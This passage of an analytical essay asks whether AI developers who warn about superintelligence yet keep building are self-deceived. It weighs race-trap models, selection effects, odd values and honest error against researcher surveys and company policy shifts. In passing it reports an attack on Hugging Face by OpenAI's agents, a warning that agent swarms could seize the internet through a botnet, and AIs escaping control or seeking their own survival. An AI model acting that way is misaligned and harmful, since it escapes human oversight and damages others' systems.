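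This is strong evidence against collective denial of the danger, and it also counts against the idea that nobody inside dares to speak. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people can sign petitions about a danger they don't really feel. But a chief scientist who says publicly that his industry should slow down is doing more than casually exchanging risk estimates with colleagues, particularly when his company has begun to pause some of its work.

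Most of this dissent concerns the pace of the whole industry, and an employee can support a general slowdown without questioning whether their own company should exist. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the AI companies, wrote on X that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against the companies' public statements. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in Massachusetts and elsewhere that would require outside audits. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Employees who want all companies to slow down could check whether their own company is sincere by asking what its lobbyists are doing.

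A few insiders question their own company. Carlsmith says he has heard that Anthropic suffers from groupthink and is too confident that it would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives when the two conflicted. He couldn't judge from outside whether this was true. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would, "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

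## Explanations that need no self-deception

A company can call the AI race dangerous and stay in it without deceiving itself. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why two companies might both continue when both would rather stop. If the two chief executives meant what they said, they could be racing with accurate beliefs about the danger and about themselves.

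The same behaviour could arise because the most optimistic people start the companies, because some developers have unusual values, or because people are overconfident about hard projects. Each explanation predicts something that motivated reasoning doesn't, so an observer with the right evidence could distinguish it from motivated reasoning.

### A race that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The first firm to reach AGI wins a large prize, but a catastrophe hits every firm, including any that stayed out. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. In an account by the University of Chicago's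 Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer any catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 1 to the company that builds it safely, a catastrophe is worth −2 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds it. A company with no rivals would expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 from building AGI, so it would not build it. Now suppose there are four equal companies. If one leaves while the others continue, it expects −0.8, because it is still exposed to a catastrophe but can no longer win. If it stays, its one-in-four chance of winning adds 0.15, for a total of −0.65. Each company therefore stays, although all four would get 0 if they stopped together.

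This example assumes that one company's departure does nothing to reduce the danger. But in the Chicago model, if a company can convincingly commit itself to caution, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that rivals slow down in response to one company's restraint, but only partly.

Gan models three companies during a "takeoff" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, it would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition in the model to reproduce them.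 The figures therefore illustrate how much faster rational companies could go than they would jointly choose, and are not a forecast.

Economists and philosophers had studied this kind of trap well before ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards each other. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is

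1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. With five teams, µ = 2 and maximum enmity, the chance is 60%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20%. A developer who thinks very badly of its rivals will therefore take less care, and it makes no difference to the result whether that low opinion is fair.

Whether more competitors make the race safer depends on the assumptions. In the formula above, extra teams add danger. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does. Under those conditions, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

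Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race is most dangerous with two rivals if they value winning much less than survival. The benefit of being slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1) / N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 with two competitors and 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. A year later, Polborn and his Chicago colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, using a model in which splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that competition can delay deployment, because a company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments.

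If traps like these exist, reckless conduct is poor evidence that a developer is deluded. Fudenberg and Koh compare two clear-headed firms with a single firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop, and so overestimates the profit from continuing. If each clear-headed firm can see immediately when the other stops, competition can push them as far as the deluded firm would go, but no further. An outsider who saw only how far the technology had advanced might not be able to tell whether clear-headed or deluded developers had built it.

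A company's position on rules is more revealing, because one that races only because its rivals do should want limits that bind everyone, itself included. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and that OpenAI helped to shape the wording of July's employee petition. Both actions are consistent with wanting such limits. But a leading company also gains from a freeze that preserves its lead, so its support for a rule that would let others catch up would be better evidence. We would expect a motivated reasoner to approve of limits in general but find a fatal flaw in each specific proposal.

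### Whether racing pays

The trap explains the race only if racing serves a company's interests when its rivals race. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that it clearly does. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so that they aren't in a chess tournament even though they are playing chess. She also compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' haste doesn't make it wise to bring one in.

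*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar case about countries by revising a table of payoffs. The paper starts with the racers' own view that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

| Payoff to one side | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Racers' view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
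| Racers' view: race | 4 | 2 |
| Revised view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Revised view: race | 3 | 1 |

They lower the payoff from a mutual race because racing leaves less time for safety research and raises several risks, including an AI takeover and a preventive war. They also lower the payoff from racing alone because being first may not bring lasting dominance. For example, a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

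That conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the revised table, racing is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but the problem comes from how the outcomes are ranked. Their further argument that cooperation has benefits of its own fixes this problem. If holding back together is worth 4, a country should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. They also argue that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race no matter what, because they don't think such a rival exists.

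An online post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, calculates how dangerous AI must be before the game changes. Let q be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, W the value of winning and D the cost of doom. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D, and pausing is worth nothing. Pausing is therefore better once

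q > W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% probability of doom. Above it, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. Amodei's public estimates of catastrophe start at 10%, so on these assumptions he is in a stag hunt. Each side would then keep to an agreement without the threat of punishment, as long as it was sure the other was keeping to it too.

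Racers reply that neither side could be sure enough. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. He argued that a country could break out of such a treaty too easily when falling a few months behind might mean never catching up.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a more formal argument for racing. A rival's AI would kill you as surely as your own, so the harm is the same whether you race or wait. However terrible that harm is, it gives you no reason to wait. This holds only if your decision doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, which it would if your restraint made the rival slow down or gave researchers time to make its AI safer. Tan accepts that the choice may look different before a race starts. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner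 and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Much of this dispute is about whether rivals would stop, and reasonable people with no stake in the answer can disagree about that. But developers who sincerely believe that rivals force them to race have a strong reason to fund ways to verify what those rivals are doing, because evidence that the rivals would stop would let them stop too. Developers who prefer to keep racing have less use for that information.

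### The most hopeful of five groups

Suppose building a dangerous system has a true value of −1 to the world, and five groups can build it. Each group makes an honest estimate of that value, with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A group builds the system if its estimate is above zero.

A group goes ahead only if it overestimates the project's value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. Each group therefore has an 84% chance of holding back. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. With ten groups, it is 82%. The groups that go ahead think, on average, that the project is worth about +0.5.

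This is the unilateralist's curse, named by Nick Bostrom and two other philosophers. Nobody in the example is biased, and most of the groups judge correctly that they shouldn't build. But one group is enough to go ahead, so the outcome depends on the group that errs most in the project's favour. If a majority of the five had to agree, the chance of going ahead would be only 3%.

The errors of real AI developers are not independent, since their founders read the same papers and often worked together. If all five groups made the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many groups there were. AI developers probably fall somewhere between that case and full independence. The curse also explains the first company better than the later ones, because a founder who arrives fifth may be responding accurately to a situation that the most optimistic founder created.

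A related problem appears after the race starts. In Polborn's model, the player who most wants to win sets how reckless everyone becomes. The others may be far more cautious by temperament, but they behave just as recklessly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, so the race can favour the least careful again.

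If selection explains the developers' optimism, they should have been just as optimistic before they had shares or a position to protect, whereas motivated reasoning would make their confidence grow with their stake. The two explanations also predict different reactions to disagreement. An unbiased founder who learns that four equally well-informed groups have turned the project down should become less confident, because the refusals are evidence about its value, but a founder who wants to go ahead is more likely to decide that the other four are timid.

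### People who want something else

Some people might build superintelligence because they don't consider human extinction the worst outcome. Larry Page, who called Musk a "specieist" during a quarrel, appears to hold this view. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Page sees superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution" and has dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "we should not resist succession".

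Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people with kinder-sounding values are more dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published the day after Coxon resigned, he accuses utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. If AIs could have far more wellbeing than people, a utilitarian might think the risk worthwhile. Hendrycks cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that about 5% welcome it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks offers no survey to support these estimates.

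Much of his other evidence about the companies consists of friendships, marriages and past membership of the effective altruism movement. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. His strongest example is a hypothetical in which the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians release AIs anyway because they think AIs would govern better. That is a reason to worry about who will control a future superintelligence, but it does little to explain why these people are building one now.

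A utilitarian who wants blissful AIs needs somebody to solve alignment first, just as anyone else does. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and there is no reason to expect it to fill the universe with happiness. Other utilitarians doubt that AIs can feel anything, or think they might suffer. Effective altruists have also spent years, and a good deal of money, trying to prevent human extinction.

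Hendrycks deserves the same scrutiny as the people he criticises. He has a role at xAI, which competes with the companies he attacks, though according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* he says he holds no equity in it and takes a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. That removes most of the financial motive, but loyalty and standing could still influence him. His essay also promotes a rival moral theory, Eigenism, which gives more weight to people with whom one is more closely connected. However, he does mention that an xAI employee announced he had left after expressing views of the kind the essay condemns.

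More ordinary values could have a similar effect. A commenter on the prisoner's dilemma post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether someone dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Someone who cares mainly about living longer might accept a risk that would appal a parent of small children, even if they agreed on how large the risk was.

A developer who doesn't mind human extinction has no need to underestimate its probability, so their forecasts should be as accurate as a neutral expert's. They also wouldn't need careless rivals as a reason to build, and would continue if every rival stopped. If they still cite those rivals in public, they are misleading others about their reasons rather than deceiving themselves. A developer whose estimate of the risk of extinction falls as their project nears success looks more like a motivated reasoner.

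### Mistakes without a motive

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton that an atomic explosion might set off the hydrogen in the sea and end life on Earth. Compton later wrote that he had thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. According to Polborn, Compton decided he would stop if the odds were worse than about three in a million, but the calculation came out slightly better and the project went on.

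The bomb didn't ignite the atmosphere, but Polborn calls the calculation's precision "pure fantasy". The calculation could only be as good as the physicists' model of the explosion. If there was a 1% chance that they had the physics badly wrong, and a 10% chance of disaster if they had, the risk was at least 1,000 in a million, over 300 times Compton's limit. More careful arithmetic would not have revealed this risk.

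Compton wanted the bomb, so it is hard to tell honest error from wishful thinking in his case. A later mistake is easier to attribute to honest error. When American scientists first tested a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel, the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would be nearly inert under those conditions. It is hard to see what they could have gained from underestimating the explosion.

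Developers could misjudge superintelligence in the same way, by testing a model carefully against every failure they can think of but giving too little weight to failures they can't foresee. The five groups in the unilateralist's curse are also overconfident, since each acts on its own estimate without allowing for the error in it.

Even the belief that "we are safer than our rivals" can come from an honest mistake. Suppose every company takes ten useful precautions, but outsiders hear about only four of them. Each company's employees will then count ten at their own company and four at each of the others. They should allow for precautions they can't see, but people often don't. An unpaid visitor who spent a month inside one company could form the same impression.

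Unlike motivated reasoning, ordinary overconfidence doesn't consistently favour conclusions that benefit the reasoner. A developer who is simply too sure of its judgement should also be too sure about neutral matters, such as next year's electricity prices, and should sometimes overestimate the dangers of its own products. If its forecasts are well calibrated on everything except the safety of those products, overconfidence is a poor explanation. If someone with the same information and nothing to gain reaches the same conclusion as the developer, the developer's stake probably isn't responsible for it.

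### When a real trap supplies the excuse

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that several of these motives operate together. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he mentioned the belief that somebody else will do it if they don't, the desire to make "tons of money", and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity. One person can hold all of these motives, and they can reinforce each other.

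Selection makes a small bias matter more. If each of the five groups had a stake that raised its estimate by 0.2, a fifth of the size of its ordinary errors, the chance that a given group goes ahead would rise from 16% to 21%. The chance that at least one goes ahead would rise from 58% to 70%. A psychologist examining any one group would have great difficulty detecting a bias this small.

Suspicion can also cause the racing that seems to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can't immediately see whether a rival has stopped, and that suspect the rival may be the kind that never will. Two rational firms will almost certainly stop if trust is high enough, but if it is low enough, they race until disaster strikes, even though both would have preferred to stop. In between, either outcome is possible. So if executives at both firms come to think slightly worse of each other because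 it makes their work easier to defend, they could miss an agreement they could otherwise have reached. Each would then see the other racing and feel that their suspicion was justified.

Delay may do similar damage. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms pause when their technology is moderately ahead of what is safe, but race once it is far ahead. The model assumes that each further step adds less danger when the technology is far past the safe level, so a late pause achieves less than an early one. A company that finds reasons not to stop early can therefore reach a point where stopping really is pointless.

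If the trap is real, people can use it as an excuse without distorting the facts, as participants in Falk and Szech's experiment did with the donations that had already been destroyed. If Hana is right that resigning would achieve little, she has no reason to examine the excuse, and she may never ask what else she could do, such as campaigning for a rule that would bind every company.

The trap can excuse a company for keeping up with its rivals, but not for everything it does while keeping up. A trapped company doesn't need to move faster than its rivals force it to, or to lobby against audits that would also apply to those rivals. If it does either and says competition left it no choice, competition is only part of the explanation.

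## What is known about AI developers' own beliefs

Developers who are trapped, honestly mistaken or self-deceived may all keep building, but their beliefs probably differ. Researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists how dangerous they think AI is, and several company founders have talked about the danger for more than a decade. To interpret what these people say, we need to know how a bias would change it.

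### What each bias predicts

People who profit from AI may play down its dangers, even to themselves. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe when their careers, reputations and stock options depend on developing it freely. He compares them with tobacco companies, whose representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. If he is right, we should expect people with a stake in AI to put the chance of catastrophe lower than equally well-informed people without one.

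A bias in comparative judgements could leave a person's overall estimate of risk unchanged. Suppose an outsider thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% if a certain company builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does, and gives the company a 40% chance of getting there first. The outsider's overall estimate is 28%. An employee of the company gives it the same chance but puts the two risks at 15% and 37%, which also gives an overall estimate of about 28%.

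A survey limited to the likelihood of an AI catastrophe would show no difference between the outsider and the employee. But the outsider thinks the company is 5 points safer than its rivals, while the employee thinks it is 22 points safer, and this margin matters most to the build-first argument. Nearly all the surveys test only for denial, which predicts low estimates of risk among people with a stake. Comparative bias instead predicts high estimates combined with unusual trust in their own company.

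### What AI researchers think of the danger

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. One version of a question about extinction risk asked how likely it is that progress in AI will end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some gave very high estimates. Grace and her co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

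The latest survey in the series dates from 2024 and covers 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of these researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

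Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was below 10%, the true share who put it at 10% or more would be only 6% to 8%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that nonresponse bias is anywhere near that large. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. People who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

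Others object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the survey's framing, including from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concludes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential threat isn't the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of those invited answered the UCL survey. The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

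Who answers a survey can affect the results more than any plausible effect of a financial stake. When organisers put a similar question to the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. Like that audience, safety researchers at Anthropic chose to engage with the subject, and they have made it their career, so comparing them with ordinary conference authors would reveal little about how their shares affect their beliefs.

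### Company staff compared with academics

No published survey compares the risk estimates of people who work for frontier developers, or own shares in them, with those of similar researchers who do neither. The closest large-sample comparison is from AI Impacts, which in 2023 separated respondents in industry from those in academia. Both groups gave median risk estimates of at least 5%. This is some evidence against denial of the risk, but "industry" includes many people with no stake in a frontier developer. Academics also have an interest, since their grants and standing depend on AI too.

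*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports results by profession in more detail. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for five of the statements.

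| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

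Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as would be expected if they were in denial. But they were less inclined to think that safety work wastes time or that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The groups were also small, with about 14 people in industry and 55 in academia, judging by the averages. With groups that size, a gap as large as the one on whether the risks are overstated would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

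The large gap is between safety researchers and everyone else, but the survey included only about seven safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. They have the opposite incentive, because their jobs depend on AI being dangerous, and they probably chose those jobs because they were already worried. Field emphasises differences in knowledge instead. The least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety, and 70% of academics had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. This could explain their lack of concern without any self-interest, although people who find a danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

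Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including frontier developers, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

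Company researchers, who have a financial stake in AI, took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. If explosive growth is the danger, this is the opposite of what we would expect from people in denial. But explosive growth would also make their shares extremely valuable, so a self-serving bias could lead to the same belief. Or they may know more, having seen models that the public hasn't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) suggests another reason for the gap, which is that academics learned to avoid speculating about the future after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for overpromising.

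*The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, compares the company's staff with the American public, using polls taken that August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve. This difference is ambiguous as evidence of motive, because rapid improvement is both what the staff fear and what the company's investors are paying for. The comparison also can't separate the effect of working at Anthropic from the effect of knowing about AI.

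Some staff have estimated the danger themselves. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Both figures are at least twice the median in the 2023 survey. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employee petition of July 2026, refers to "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Its 1,171 signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

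The petition's signatories volunteered their views, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues privately disagree. Still, widespread denial of the risks would be hard to reconcile with a public warning from more than a thousand employees, some of them very senior. The petition doesn't show whether employees are biased toward their own company, because it attributes the lack of restraint to competitive pressure on every company, and signing it didn't require anyone to say which company is safest.

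A job can also narrow what people pay attention to without making them deny anything. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The developers prioritized risks to the product or the business, such as errors and lost customers, over wider harms such as job losses. They were reluctant to adopt safeguards that made the product less useful or delayed it. IBM isn't racing to build superintelligence. The study also had no comparison group of developers outside a company, so it can't show that working for a business caused these priorities.

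In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but seldom about present facts. For instance, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who dismisses the danger, agreed with Yampolskiy about what AI can do now and that extinction is unacceptable. They differed on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Honest people can easily disagree about such questions, and their wishes can affect their answers.

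### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspect that developers exaggerate the danger of AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes several versions of this claim. In one, talk of extinction is hype, on the theory that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business. In another, it distracts newspapers from present harms such as plagiarism. In a third, it persuades governments that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI, which helps those companies shape the rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture).

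The best version of the claim is that companies' warnings are sincere, but companies voice them most loudly when doing so helps them. A company can be afraid and still choose when to talk about it and which remedy to propose. In May 2023, for example, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. OpenAI could easily have afforded the lawyers that a licence would require, whereas a small competitor might not.

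Alexander thinks that all the versions he lists are "clearly false". His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 survey, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. In 2023 Hinton quit Google to warn about AI and Bengio turned to activism. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is misleading about Hinton, who had worked at Google for a decade. But leaving a well-paid job to criticise the employer's product goes against the speaker's own interests, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a warning from someone who stays.

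Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This evidence is not enough to support Alexander's claim that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former staff, which nobody has measured. Alexander is also not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the dangers of superintelligence, with Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

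His second argument is stronger. Dario Amodei and Altman formed their beliefs about the risk from superintelligence before they owned the shares in question, so the shares can't have caused those beliefs. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he discussed how to reduce that risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The written record runs to 62 pages. In a podcast interview in July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race in which safety would slide, and hoped that companies could learn to cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

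The same evidence is relevant to Amodei's enthusiasm for building AI. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to him before he joined OpenAI and advised him against his "relentless push" to scale AI up. They are among his harshest critics and would gain nothing by claiming he held his convictions earlier than he did. If their account is right, he had both the fear and the urge to build before he had a company, which fits a selection effect better than a belief that grew with his wealth. Their account doesn't establish when he came to believe that a company of his own would lower the total risk.

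Developers who were sincere early on may still have become opportunistic later. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns, but not the threat he had called the greatest in 2015. This suggests that he adapted his message to his audience. But the omission doesn't fit well with regulatory capture as a motive, because a hearing about licensing dangerous AI was the ideal place to use the fear of extinction. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties only on developers of very expensive models and so spared most small competitors.

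The heads of other technology companies have dismissed fears about AI, though they would presumably have talked about extinction if doing so sold AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, told *The New Yorker* later that year that he had never worried about the technology. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. These statements fit the denial hypothesis much better than anything Anthropic's staff have said, although all three may have considered the matter fairly and disagreed.

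The claim that AI warnings are marketing is wrong about where the warnings came from, but may sometimes be right about how companies use them. Neither point shows how dangerous AI is. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, whether a danger is real doesn't depend on whether discussing it is profitable.

### When companies change their minds

A developer's change of position can be more informative than a fixed position, because we can compare it with what else changed at the time. A developer who follows the evidence should change position when the evidence changes, while one who follows their interests should find good reasons to drop a promise shortly before keeping it would hurt those interests.

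In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' dangers. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic had also hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had become more interested in economic growth.

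This competitive-trap argument may well be correct. But OpenAI and Google were already racing when Anthropic made the promise, so the main reason for dropping it existed from the start. By its own account, Anthropic had since lost hope that others would follow. A pause in 2026 would also have cost it far more revenue than a pause in 2023. The timing is therefore consistent with a sincere loss of hope, but also with a financially convenient one.

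Seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, although in 2023 he had thought a pause "made little sense". He changed his mind because of two new developments in 2026, AI's help in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both were bad news for an AI company. In his September essay, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

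Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, grants that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is sincere in his concern. "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying," he writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But he thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions outweigh his fear, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to make other companies do the testing and auditing it already does. He also expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

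Amodei partly confirms this reading when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A proposal that requires no sacrifice from its author isn't a statement against interest. He did make one unilateral offer, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. A rule that benefits Anthropic can also benefit everyone else. Karpf's criticism is a reason to compare the proposals with what a disinterested regulator would want, but it doesn't show that they fall short of that standard.

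In February Anthropic gave up a restriction that applied only to itself, and in September its chief executive asked for restrictions on everyone. These actions are consistent with a company that wants to hold back but can't unless its competitors do too, and also with a company protecting its lead.

A more direct test came in November 2026, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. METR had seen internal data and judged that the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

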